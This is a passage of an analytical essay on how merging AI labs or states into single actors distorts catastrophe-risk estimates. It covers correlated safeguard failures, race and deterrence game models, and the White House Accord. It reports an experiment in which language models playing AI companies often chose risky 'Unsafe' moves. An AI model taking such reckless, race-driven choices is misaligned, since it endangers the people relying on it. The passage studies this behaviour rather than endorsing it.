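A common cause concentrates failures in the same years, which makes it more likely that all the labs fail but less likely that at least one does. Modelling the group as one lab with a 5 per cent risk is right only in the last row.

The number of units is useful here only if we know how likely they are to fail together. Suppose each lab has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and a tenth of that chance comes from a cause that would make every lab fail. The chance that two labs both fail is then 0.7 per cent. With 50 labs, the chance that all of them fail is still 0.5 per cent.

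Nuclear engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model. According to a handbook by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the model assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group, never just part of it. In its own models, the NRC instead uses records of past failures to estimate how often one component fails alone, how often exactly two fail together, and so on. But the handbook accepts the beta-factor model when data on common causes are limited, as they are for AI labs.

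An analyst also has to decide which components could fail from the same cause. In 1998, the packing failed in both the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, although using two kinds of pump is meant to reduce the chance of losing both. An analysis that treated each pump as a single unit would have missed the part they had in common. The NRC still recommends noting this risk as an uncertainty rather than modelling shared parts separately, because there are so few data on them that the added uncertainty would outweigh the benefit of the extra detail.

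The problem also arises inside a lab that relies on several safety techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10 per cent, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

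Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which they might fail. One condition is that developers cannot or will not accept a "safety tax", the extra money or lost performance involved in making a system safe. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure conditions, although some share fewer than others. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can suggest which techniques might fail together but not how often they would.

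Dung and Mai add that a less reliable technique can be the better choice if it fails at different times from the others. Suppose a lab's main safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If a second safeguard fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first does, the risk that both fail is 5 per cent. If the second instead fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, that risk is 2 per cent.

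### Averages

If risk grows with the square of speed, as in the earlier example, merging labs into an average lab also gives the wrong risk. Labs at speeds of 0.2 and 0.8 have risks of 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34, but a single lab at the mean speed of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25.

This is an example of *Jensen's inequality*. If a curve gets steeper as it rises, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average. Merging then understates risk, because the fast lab adds more danger than the slow lab saves. For a smooth curve f, the size of the error is roughly

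average of f(x) − f(average x) ≈ ½ × f″ × variance of x

where f″ measures how sharply the curve bends at the average. For the square, the formula is exact and gives the missing 0.09.

The error reverses if each increase in speed adds less danger than the one before. The figures in Gan's model follow this pattern. The probability of catastrophe is 33 per cent if labs put 3.1 per cent of their computing power into capability research, 75 per cent if they put in 50 per cent, and 81 per cent if they put in 95 per cent.

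Suppose two labs have research shares of 3.1 and 95 per cent. The industry's total hazard would be 0.40 if every lab had the first share and 1.66 if every lab had the second. If each lab contributes half of its figure, their combined hazard is 1.03, which makes the probability of catastrophe 64 per cent. A single lab with their average research share of 49 per cent would have a hazard of 1.39 and a probability of about 75 per cent, so merging the labs overstates the risk in this case.

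Forecasters can make the same mistake by averaging hazards across possible worlds. Gan reports results for two levels of full-speed risk, 25 and 75 per cent. Someone who thinks these are equally likely should put the risk at 50 per cent. Averaging the two hazards and then converting the result to a probability gives 57 per cent.

If danger starts at a threshold, merging labs into one actor with their average speed can understate or overstate the risk. Suppose labs are dangerous only at speeds above 0.6. Labs at 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5, so the merged model shows no danger even though the second lab is dangerous. Labs at 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.7, so the merged model counts both as dangerous when only the second is.

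### The splitting test

A modeller can catch many of these errors by describing one actor as three and running the model again. The computed risk should stay the same if only the description has changed.

Suppose a lab has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of 0.69. If the modeller relabels it as three labs and gives each a third of the hazard, each has a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the total risk is still 50 per cent. If each lab keeps the whole hazard and the labs fail independently, the total rises to 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³). Dividing the probability by three instead of the hazard also changes the total, because three independent risks of 16.7 per cent combine to 42 per cent.

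Dividing the hazard is right if a company has only reorganised its lab into three divisions with the same staff, chips and experiments. If two new labs have instead opened and built their own models, the risk should probably rise. Gan calculates results with a fixed hazard for the industry and with a fixed hazard for each lab.

A new lab may add only part of its hazard to the total. If half of each lab's hazard comes from a flaw that all three labs share, the modeller should count that half once and the other half three times. The total is then twice one lab's hazard, and the risk is 75 per cent.

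The test also applies to safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and an engineer redescribes it as two filters that each miss 10 per cent. A model that treats them as independent now gives a miss rate of 1 per cent, although the software has not changed.

Unlike merely counting the labs as one actor, a real merger removes their reason to race each other, even if they keep running the same projects.

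### The unilateralist's curse

Splitting a decision among several actors can be dangerous even if they all want the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can carry out a project alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The project's value to the common good is the same whoever does it. Each member estimates this value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

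The errors are not biased towards optimism, but the most optimistic member decides what happens. If p is the chance that one member wrongly judges a harmful project to be good, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One member then has a 16 per cent chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one member makes it is about 50 per cent in a group of four and 97 per cent in a group of twenty. The table shows how the result for five labs depends on who decides.

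| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One typical lab | 16% |
| Any of five labs | 58% |
| A majority of five labs | 3% |
| Five labs that average their estimates | 1% |

A modeller who treats the five labs as one actor could mean any of the other three rows, all of which understate the danger. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. The rabbits became one of the country's worst pests.

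The reverse problem arises when any member can block a project. If a safety agreement is worth +1 and needs all five labs to sign, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one wrongly rejects it. A model that treats the labs as one actor would underestimate the chance that the agreement fails, just as it underestimated the chance that the harmful project goes ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share information, hold a vote or defer to an institution. Without talking to one another, they can also demand stronger evidence before acting. If projects are as likely to be good as bad and vary in value about as much as the errors in people's estimates do, each member of a group of four should act only when they estimate the project's value at more than 1. This cuts the chance that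 a project worth −1 goes ahead from 50 to 9 per cent, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

The main objection to the principle comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks often brought about what people now see as progress, and that the principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record does not support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and suggest that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. The objection is serious for anyone who wants a general rule of conduct, but it does not change the calculation for a project that really is harmful.

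The assumption of independent errors matters more to a modeller. If half of the variance in each lab's error comes from a source that all five share, such as a flawed safety test, the chance that at least one lab goes ahead falls from 58 to about 41 per cent. If the errors are identical, it falls to 16 per cent, the figure for a single lab. N should therefore count separate judgments, and if five labs copy one assessment, it should be closer to one than to five.

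Deciding who belongs to the group is also hard. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who thought a project was harmful may never have developed the ability to carry it out. A vote among those who can act would exclude them and favour the project.

### How the list of possibilities affects estimates

All of these calculations need probabilities, which often come from experts' judgment. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, show that such judgments change with how the possibilities are divided up, an effect called *partition dependence*. People's estimates lean towards giving every listed possibility the same probability, and Fox and Clemen suggest this happens because people start from an equal split and then adjust too little for what they know.

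For example, suppose the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, but a forecaster starts by giving every option equal probability and moves only four-fifths of the way from there to 10 per cent. If the options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the forecaster starts at 50 per cent and ends at 18 per cent. If "catastrophe" is divided into five options according to whether it begins at lab A, B, C, D or E, the forecaster starts at five-sixths and ends at about 25 per cent. Listing the labs separately raises the estimate by about 7 percentage points without any new evidence.

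The list of actors can also change who looks most dangerous. Someone who knows nothing and splits probability evenly between "an American lab", "a Chinese lab" and "someone else" gives American labs one-third. If the list names four American labs separately and keeps the other two options, the American labs' combined share rises to two-thirds.

Asking for a range instead of a single number does not solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which the lower and upper probabilities that untrained people gave also depended on the list. A survey designer can at least measure the effect by asking one group of experts for the total risk and a similar group for the risk from each lab. If the second group's answers add up to a much higher total, the list may account for part of the difference.

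## AI labs as one industry or as separate competitors

### The 2016 race model

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

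A team's utility is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is at its maximum of 1, a team considers losing as bad as disaster. A single team would have no rivals and would choose full safety, so a model that merged the teams into one would show no risk.

The table works out the probability of disaster for teams with maximum enmity.

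| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that extra teams can increase the danger, and that knowledge of capabilities also increases it. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. But extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than caution (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the best of five teams is usually very skilled, and a team that knows it is very skilled can be careful and still have a good chance of winning.

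The model has only one winner, and the losers' precautions make no difference. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) points out that both assumptions matter, because several companies could each have a dangerous product on the market.

### Gan's model of racing labs

In Armstrong's model, each team makes a single choice and the race ends. Gan's model covers a longer period of development, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, uses another 5 per cent for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. Compute doubles every six months, so even a lab that does very little research eventually reaches the end point.

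A lab creates danger by keeping a capable model in use, which adds hazard every month, and by training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers. Delay gives this knowledge more time to grow, but it also adds months of exposure to existing models. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the *value of a month*, V. In the baseline scenario, V is positive, and it is larger when labs do more research.

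Suppose one of N labs considers a month's delay. If every lab delayed, total hazard would fall by V, but each lab contributes only one Nth of the hazard, so its own delay reduces the total by V/N. The delay also has two costs for the lab. It receives its payoff a month later, which costs r, the monthly discount rate, and it loses ground in the contest for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, and the prize makes up a share π of the labs' combined value, so this loss comes to κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay if

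V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, after multiplying by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the *hurdle* that the value of a month must reach before a racing lab will slow down. A single decision-maker for the whole industry counts all of V and has no rivals, so its hurdle is only r. With three labs, r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, a racing lab's hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the single decision-maker's, and the contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of it.

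| Who chooses the pace | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 10.6 or 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan calculated the top row for a common rule that binds three labs, but setting N to 1 in the formula gives the same hurdle. Most of the increase in risk comes from adding the first rival. Treating two labs as one understates the risk by 47 percentage points, while counting three labs when there are five understates it by only 6.

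These are scenario numbers, not estimates, and the row for three labs is an input. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Gan assumed that three racing labs would put half of their compute into capability research, then chose κ to produce that split. The size of the prize, the discount rate and the growth of compute are also assumptions. The model's contribution is the difference between the row for three labs and the other rows.

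Those differences depend on the inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 points to 21. If arriving early is half as decisive, three racing labs take 29.4 months and the risk is 49 per cent. A decision-maker who could delay by at most a year would cut the risk only to 47 per cent.

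The row for four or five labs is also hard to take literally. The labs put 95 per cent of their compute into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, which leaves none to serve customers. This can happen in the model because its payoffs leave out customer revenue. Real labs need that revenue, so they would probably not go this fast.

Merging the labs would matter much less if speed did not help them win. If the prize went to a lab chosen at random, three separate labs would take 55 months and the risk would be 12 per cent, against 6 per cent for a single decision-maker. But the contest is only part of the problem. If each lab took into account all the danger from its own research and still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33 per cent.

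Gan also describes a case in which separate labs behave exactly like one actor. In this case, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, and any lab that speeds up research raises the danger from the frontier that it also depends on. The hurdle therefore falls back to r. Real open-source releases have a weaker effect because labs publish late and keep some research private.

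### What it means to add a lab

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute. If three labs have 4 units each, adding a fourth raises the industry's total from 12 to 16. But the baseline assigns each of the N labs 1/N of the industry's hazard, so at any given research share, four labs together are no more dangerous than three. This assumption isolates the effect of rivalry, but by the splitting test it is better suited to relabelling existing labs than to adding a new one.

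Gan therefore also tries a version in which each lab's hazard stays fixed when others join. With each lab at one-third of the original industry's hazard, the hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

The prize's share of total value, π, shrinks as the number of labs, N, grows, because each new lab adds value of its own. The hurdle is 7.5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so beyond three labs each lab slows down a little. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because more labs could cause a catastrophe. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that each lab's research share would fall from 50 per cent with three labs to roughly 43 with four and 34 with five, while the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 per cent to about 83 and 87. Someone who watched only one typical lab would see it become more careful and could miss the rise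 in risk across the industry.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. If the industry has 12 units of resources, three firms get 4 each and four firms get 3 each. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety, and when there are more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster. This model comes closer than Gan's to isolating the effect of merging, because the industry's total resources don't change with the number of firms.

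The model also has a *critical market size*. Below this number of firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Above the critical size, it would therefore be a mistake to treat the industry as one actor and infer from the race that the labs think AGI is worth the risk.

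The critical size also matters for compute policy. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical size, the extra resources can also make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. A regulator who counts too few independent firms could therefore expect a cap on compute to make AGI more dangerous when the cap would make it safer.

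Polborn had earlier found that a larger number of rivals can make them less reckless. In that model, each player chooses how powerful a technology to build. The most powerful one determines the risk to everyone, while more powerful technologies are more likely to win. All the players can stay at a given level of power only if a 1 per cent increase in one player's power would reduce the chance of survival by at least

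α(N − 1)π / [N(N + π)] per cent

Here π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe (Gan uses π differently), and α measures how much power helps a player win. If α is 1 and π is 0.5, the threshold is 0.10 with two players, 0.073 with five and 0.043 with ten, so restraint becomes easier to sustain as players join. By this formula, restraint is hardest to sustain with two players whenever players value winning less than they fear catastrophe.

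The two models combine the danger from each player differently. In Gan's baseline, a lab's restraint does less for its own survival as the industry grows, because its share of the hazard shrinks. In Polborn's model, a player who goes further than everyone else bears the full increase in risk, however many rivals there are. With many rivals, a small advantage is also less likely to decide who wins.

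The players in Polborn's model also end up at the same level of power even if they value winning differently, so they could look like one actor. But the player who values winning most determines which levels they can sustain. A modeller who gave the merged actor average preferences would overestimate the players' restraint.

### Rivals that hold back

One lab might be able to slow its rivals by setting an example. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that in the fixed-pool model, a firm that credibly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a weaker effect. If one of three labs adopts the very low research share set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve.

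If one lab holds back slightly, its rivals may speed up. In Gan's model with N labs, rivals follow its example only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps whether it wins or loses. The prize must be more than 3 times that amount with three labs, 8 times with four and 15 times with five. With two labs, any prize is enough. A forecast based on two labs could therefore overestimate how well leading by example works in a larger industry.

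In Gan's model, labs cannot change their research share once they have chosen it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. Safety advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

Two patterns of behaviour can then be stable. In *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. In *pacing*, firms that are tied stop at the safety threshold and advance only as fast as safety does. If one firm is ahead, it stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits while the other races to catch up. When the hazard is low, racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable, and when it is high, only pacing is. If the hazard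 is high enough, two rivals can therefore be as cautious as a single owner without any agreement.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's formulas shows what a joint owner would do. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If the owner has to choose between pacing both firms and racing both forever, starting from the safety threshold, pacing is better when the effective hazard of racing is more than

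(1 − g)(α − β)

If racing makes both firms' profits grow at 20 per cent a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the cutoff is 10 per cent a year. But a firm that races alone gains at rate α until its rival responds. At intermediate hazards, the same two firms could either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In the 2016 model, disaster was more likely when firms knew their rivals' capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the others react. Transparency helps if firms can respond to what they see, but it can do harm if they can only decide once how much safety to give up.

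Rivals can also delay deployment because each wants another firm to take the risk first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to deploy a new AI immediately or test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals whether the AI is safe, while private testing may miss a problem. A firm that deploys early keeps more than half of the market if its product turns out to be safe.

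The advantage of deploying first can start a race, but a firm can also wait and learn from its rival's launch. When early deployment is fairly likely to be safe, the firms may race. At higher levels of risk, one or both firms wait, even though their joint profits would be higher if both deployed immediately. Treating them as one profit-maximising actor would then overstate how soon they deploy and make the industry look more fragile than it is.

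Similar technology strengthens both the incentive to launch early and the incentive to wait for the rival to launch first. Suppose each firm's AI has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. The chance that both are safe is 64 per cent if the risks are independent and 80 per cent if the technologies share every flaw. The higher chance makes an early launch more attractive, because a lead is worth most when the rival will also have a safe product to sell. But the rival's launch also reveals more about a firm's own AI. If a private test catches half of all unsafe systems, a firm whose AI passes still faces an 11 per cent risk. Seeing the rival deploy safely cuts this to 5 per cent if the correlation between the technologies is 0.5, and to zero if they share every flaw. Choi and colleagues find that, overall, more similar technology makes a race more likely.

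This model fits faulty products better than human extinction, because it assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe AI after one period with no further harm. If the first firm's failure were irreversible and destroyed both firms, the second firm would gain nothing from waiting to see it. Choi and colleagues also find that when the potential harm to society is large, it is often best for society if neither firm deploys early, even if the firms would profit from doing so.

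### A race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the part of AI companies. In each round, every company chose Safe, which moved it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moved it forward by 1.5 and brought a larger immediate reward. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The leading company won 100 points but could lose everything, with a probability equal to its proportion of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Companies that tied for the lead shared the prize, and those behind faced no risk of a setback.

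In races between two companies, the models' rates of choosing Unsafe over the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People who had played the same game in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han averaged 56 per cent, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54 per cent. Despite the similar averages, the opponent's previous move was the best predictor of a person's next choice but was of little use in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

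Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two of the models. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe over whole races, averaged over the three risk levels. The two-company figures come from a separate set of races.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 55% |
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

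The jump for GPT-5.4-nano between two and three companies looks like Gan's forecast, but adding companies also lengthened the instructions and changed the payoffs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of rivals. When everyone chose Safe, each company earned 1 point a round with two companies, 0.33 with three and −0.2 with five. From three companies to five, neither model's rate rose steadily.

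Small changes in wording had larger effects than increasing the number of companies from three to five. Changing the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the players understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules, it recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time.

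The game also leaves out the shared hazard, because a setback harms only the company that has it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether more labs would make a real race more dangerous. It is stronger evidence against using one average player to represent several, since players with nearly the same average followed different rules.

### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the American president signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check these controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop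 AI.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. In Gan's model, the hurdle depends only on the number of labs, the discount rate, the size of the prize and the value of a head start, and the accord changes none of these. The conclusion therefore does not depend on the scenario's uncertain numbers, though it does depend on what the model leaves out.

Even in the model, an accord can make the race safer without slowing it. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, but the risk would still fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share would cut the risk to 4 per cent. The forecast that labs would speed up is also doubtful, because safety and capability research would then use all their compute, again leaving none for customers.

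The accord could slow the race if it made a head start less valuable. For example, if customers refused to buy a model until an independent auditor had approved it, a lab that finished early might have to wait. The effect could be substantial, since Gan finds that three labs take 29.4 months instead of 18 when the contest is half as decisive. The accord does not require an auditor's approval before release, so customers or governments would have to add that requirement.

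Information could also affect speed. In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and cannot react to what an audit finds. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can react, and restraint is easier for those firms when they can see each other's capabilities. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, which might reveal something about their progress, but the accord does not require them to publish audit results. The accord's effect on speed may therefore depend on what the labs learn about one another, which Gan's model cannot capture.

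Gan's three identical labs are also a rough stand-in for the signatories. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the others, so it can profit from a race whoever wins. The other five differ in resources and in how much they would gain from being first. If they behave like Polborn's players, their pace will depend on the company that values winning most, and an accord that reassures the average signatory may not slow them down.

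## States as single players, with and without the labs inside them

Models of competition between countries usually treat the United States and China as two players, each with one estimate of the danger and one decision to make. The labs either do not appear or do what their governments want.

### RAND's models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, presents a simple game between two countries. Each chooses a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents catastrophes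 such as misuse or loss of control.

Accelerating against a cautious rival is worth it if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, a country gains 2.4 from accelerating, before subtracting c. It will accelerate if c is 2, but if c is 3 it will stay cautious as long as it expects its rival to do the same.

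Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared belief in the danger could make restraint stable. This depends on their premise that countries guide the choice and companies follow. Suppose the cost to a country is 3, but the choice belongs to a company that would receive the whole prize and bear only a third of the country's losses. The company weighs a gain of 2.4 against a loss of 1 and accelerates, even if its government is fully convinced of the danger. Treating a country and its companies as one player can also exaggerate the danger. If the cost is 2, a government would race, but a company that kept a quarter of the prize and bore all the losses would not.

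In a longer version of the game, the countries earn interim returns until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C a country's return when both are cautious, and F its return when it alone accelerates. If each country keeps to one path throughout, mutual caution is stable when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With a cost of 2 and p at 0.9, the left-hand side is only 0.04, so a small interim reward for caution would prevent the race. But much of the interim return goes to companies as revenue, and a company that earns more by releasing products early may gain from rushing even if its country loses. Abraham and colleagues say a fuller model should include private firms, additional states and differing perceptions of risk, among other things.

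*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND paper, adds sabotage as an option. Cooperation would bring the two countries the most economic growth, but in a single round each does best to sabotage the other. Repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible all worsen the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative risks, such as misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

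Treating each country as one actor is fairly reasonable for the sabotage result, because governments decide whether their agencies attack foreign data centres. It is less reasonable for the cooperative result, because a government also needs its companies to comply to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at a later stage, when two "risk-neutral sovereign agents" are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Risk-neutral players care only about the average outcome. Tan gives the one that deploys first, the leader, and the other, the follower, these payoffs:

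Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of AGI, S is the follower's share of it, π is the probability that the AGI is safe, D is each player's loss in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of the investment. A player deploys once leading has a higher expected payoff than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out. The players therefore deploy as soon as V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], regardless of the size of D.

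Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), π is 80 per cent, I is 10 and D is 100. Each player is willing to deploy when V passes 12.5, but the leader's expected payoff is negative until V reaches 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

This result assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy at the same risk. If both could wait, the alternative to leading would be a world with no deployment and no catastrophe, and D would matter again. The assumption explains why Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether greater danger encourages restraint. Countries in Tan's model take their rival's acceleration for granted, while those in Abraham and colleagues' model choose before the race starts.

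Tan argues that the cancellation still holds with any number of players. That seems right if each player expects someone else to deploy at the same risk, which is easier to believe when there are more players. Merging labs into states therefore does not create the suicide region.

It can, however, hide differences in how safe the players think they are. If a player puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70, the threshold for V in the example falls from 12.5 to zero, because deploying first also prevents a riskier attempt. Tan calls this added benefit the "saviour premium". If the player instead puts its rival's chance at 90 per cent, it waits until V reaches 25. A government that thought its country's labs were on average as safe as the rival's would not feel this added pressure to deploy first, but one of its labs might feel it strongly.

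Tan's remedies also depend on who the players are. One is for a regulator to make the leader post collateral of 2D, which it would lose by deploying without an independent safety certificate. A government could demand this from a company, but there is no regulator above two sovereign states. Tan also accepts that no player could afford the full amount. The other remedy is to share the prize, which states could do by treaty. In the example, the follower would need 40 per cent of the value.

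The figure of 2D fails the splitting test because it is D multiplied by the number of players. If a modeller split each of the two countries into five labs and gave every lab the loss D, the same derivation would give 10D, even though the world would lose no more.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage by rivals could keep the peace by deterring any state from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

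Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the most destabilising AI stays with rational actors, and that each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge. Their conclusion that no state will bid for AI dominance also assumes that whoever receives the threat can stop the project. If a company is running the project, the warning may go to a government that did not start it and does not know how far it has progressed.

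Even if the threat of sabotage deters nobody, an attack that disables a data centre can still delay its owner's project, whatever the government intended. But how well this works depends on the number of labs. Suppose each attack has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target. If a country has one national project, the chance of stopping it is 80 per cent. If it has five labs, any of which could finish, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping all five is about 33 per cent. A model that treats those five labs as one project would therefore overstate how well sabotage works.

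### The argument that racing defeats itself

Some people argue that the United States must build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, before China does. This argument assumes that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants both assumptions and argues that they make racing self-defeating.

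If China believed that American ASI would leave it defenceless, it might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. If it could steal the research instead, the United States would gain little from going first. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand what ASI was worth, could not see the project, or expected to win. If China did not understand what ASI was worth, there would be no rival to race against. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide such a large project, and China would expect to win only if the race were too close to leave time for safety.

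A system that could defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of. Building it would probably require a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. A sudden jump leaves little time to develop controls.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, the racer should get 2 and the other 0, but their printed table swaps these two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice in every case and contradict their text. With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too.

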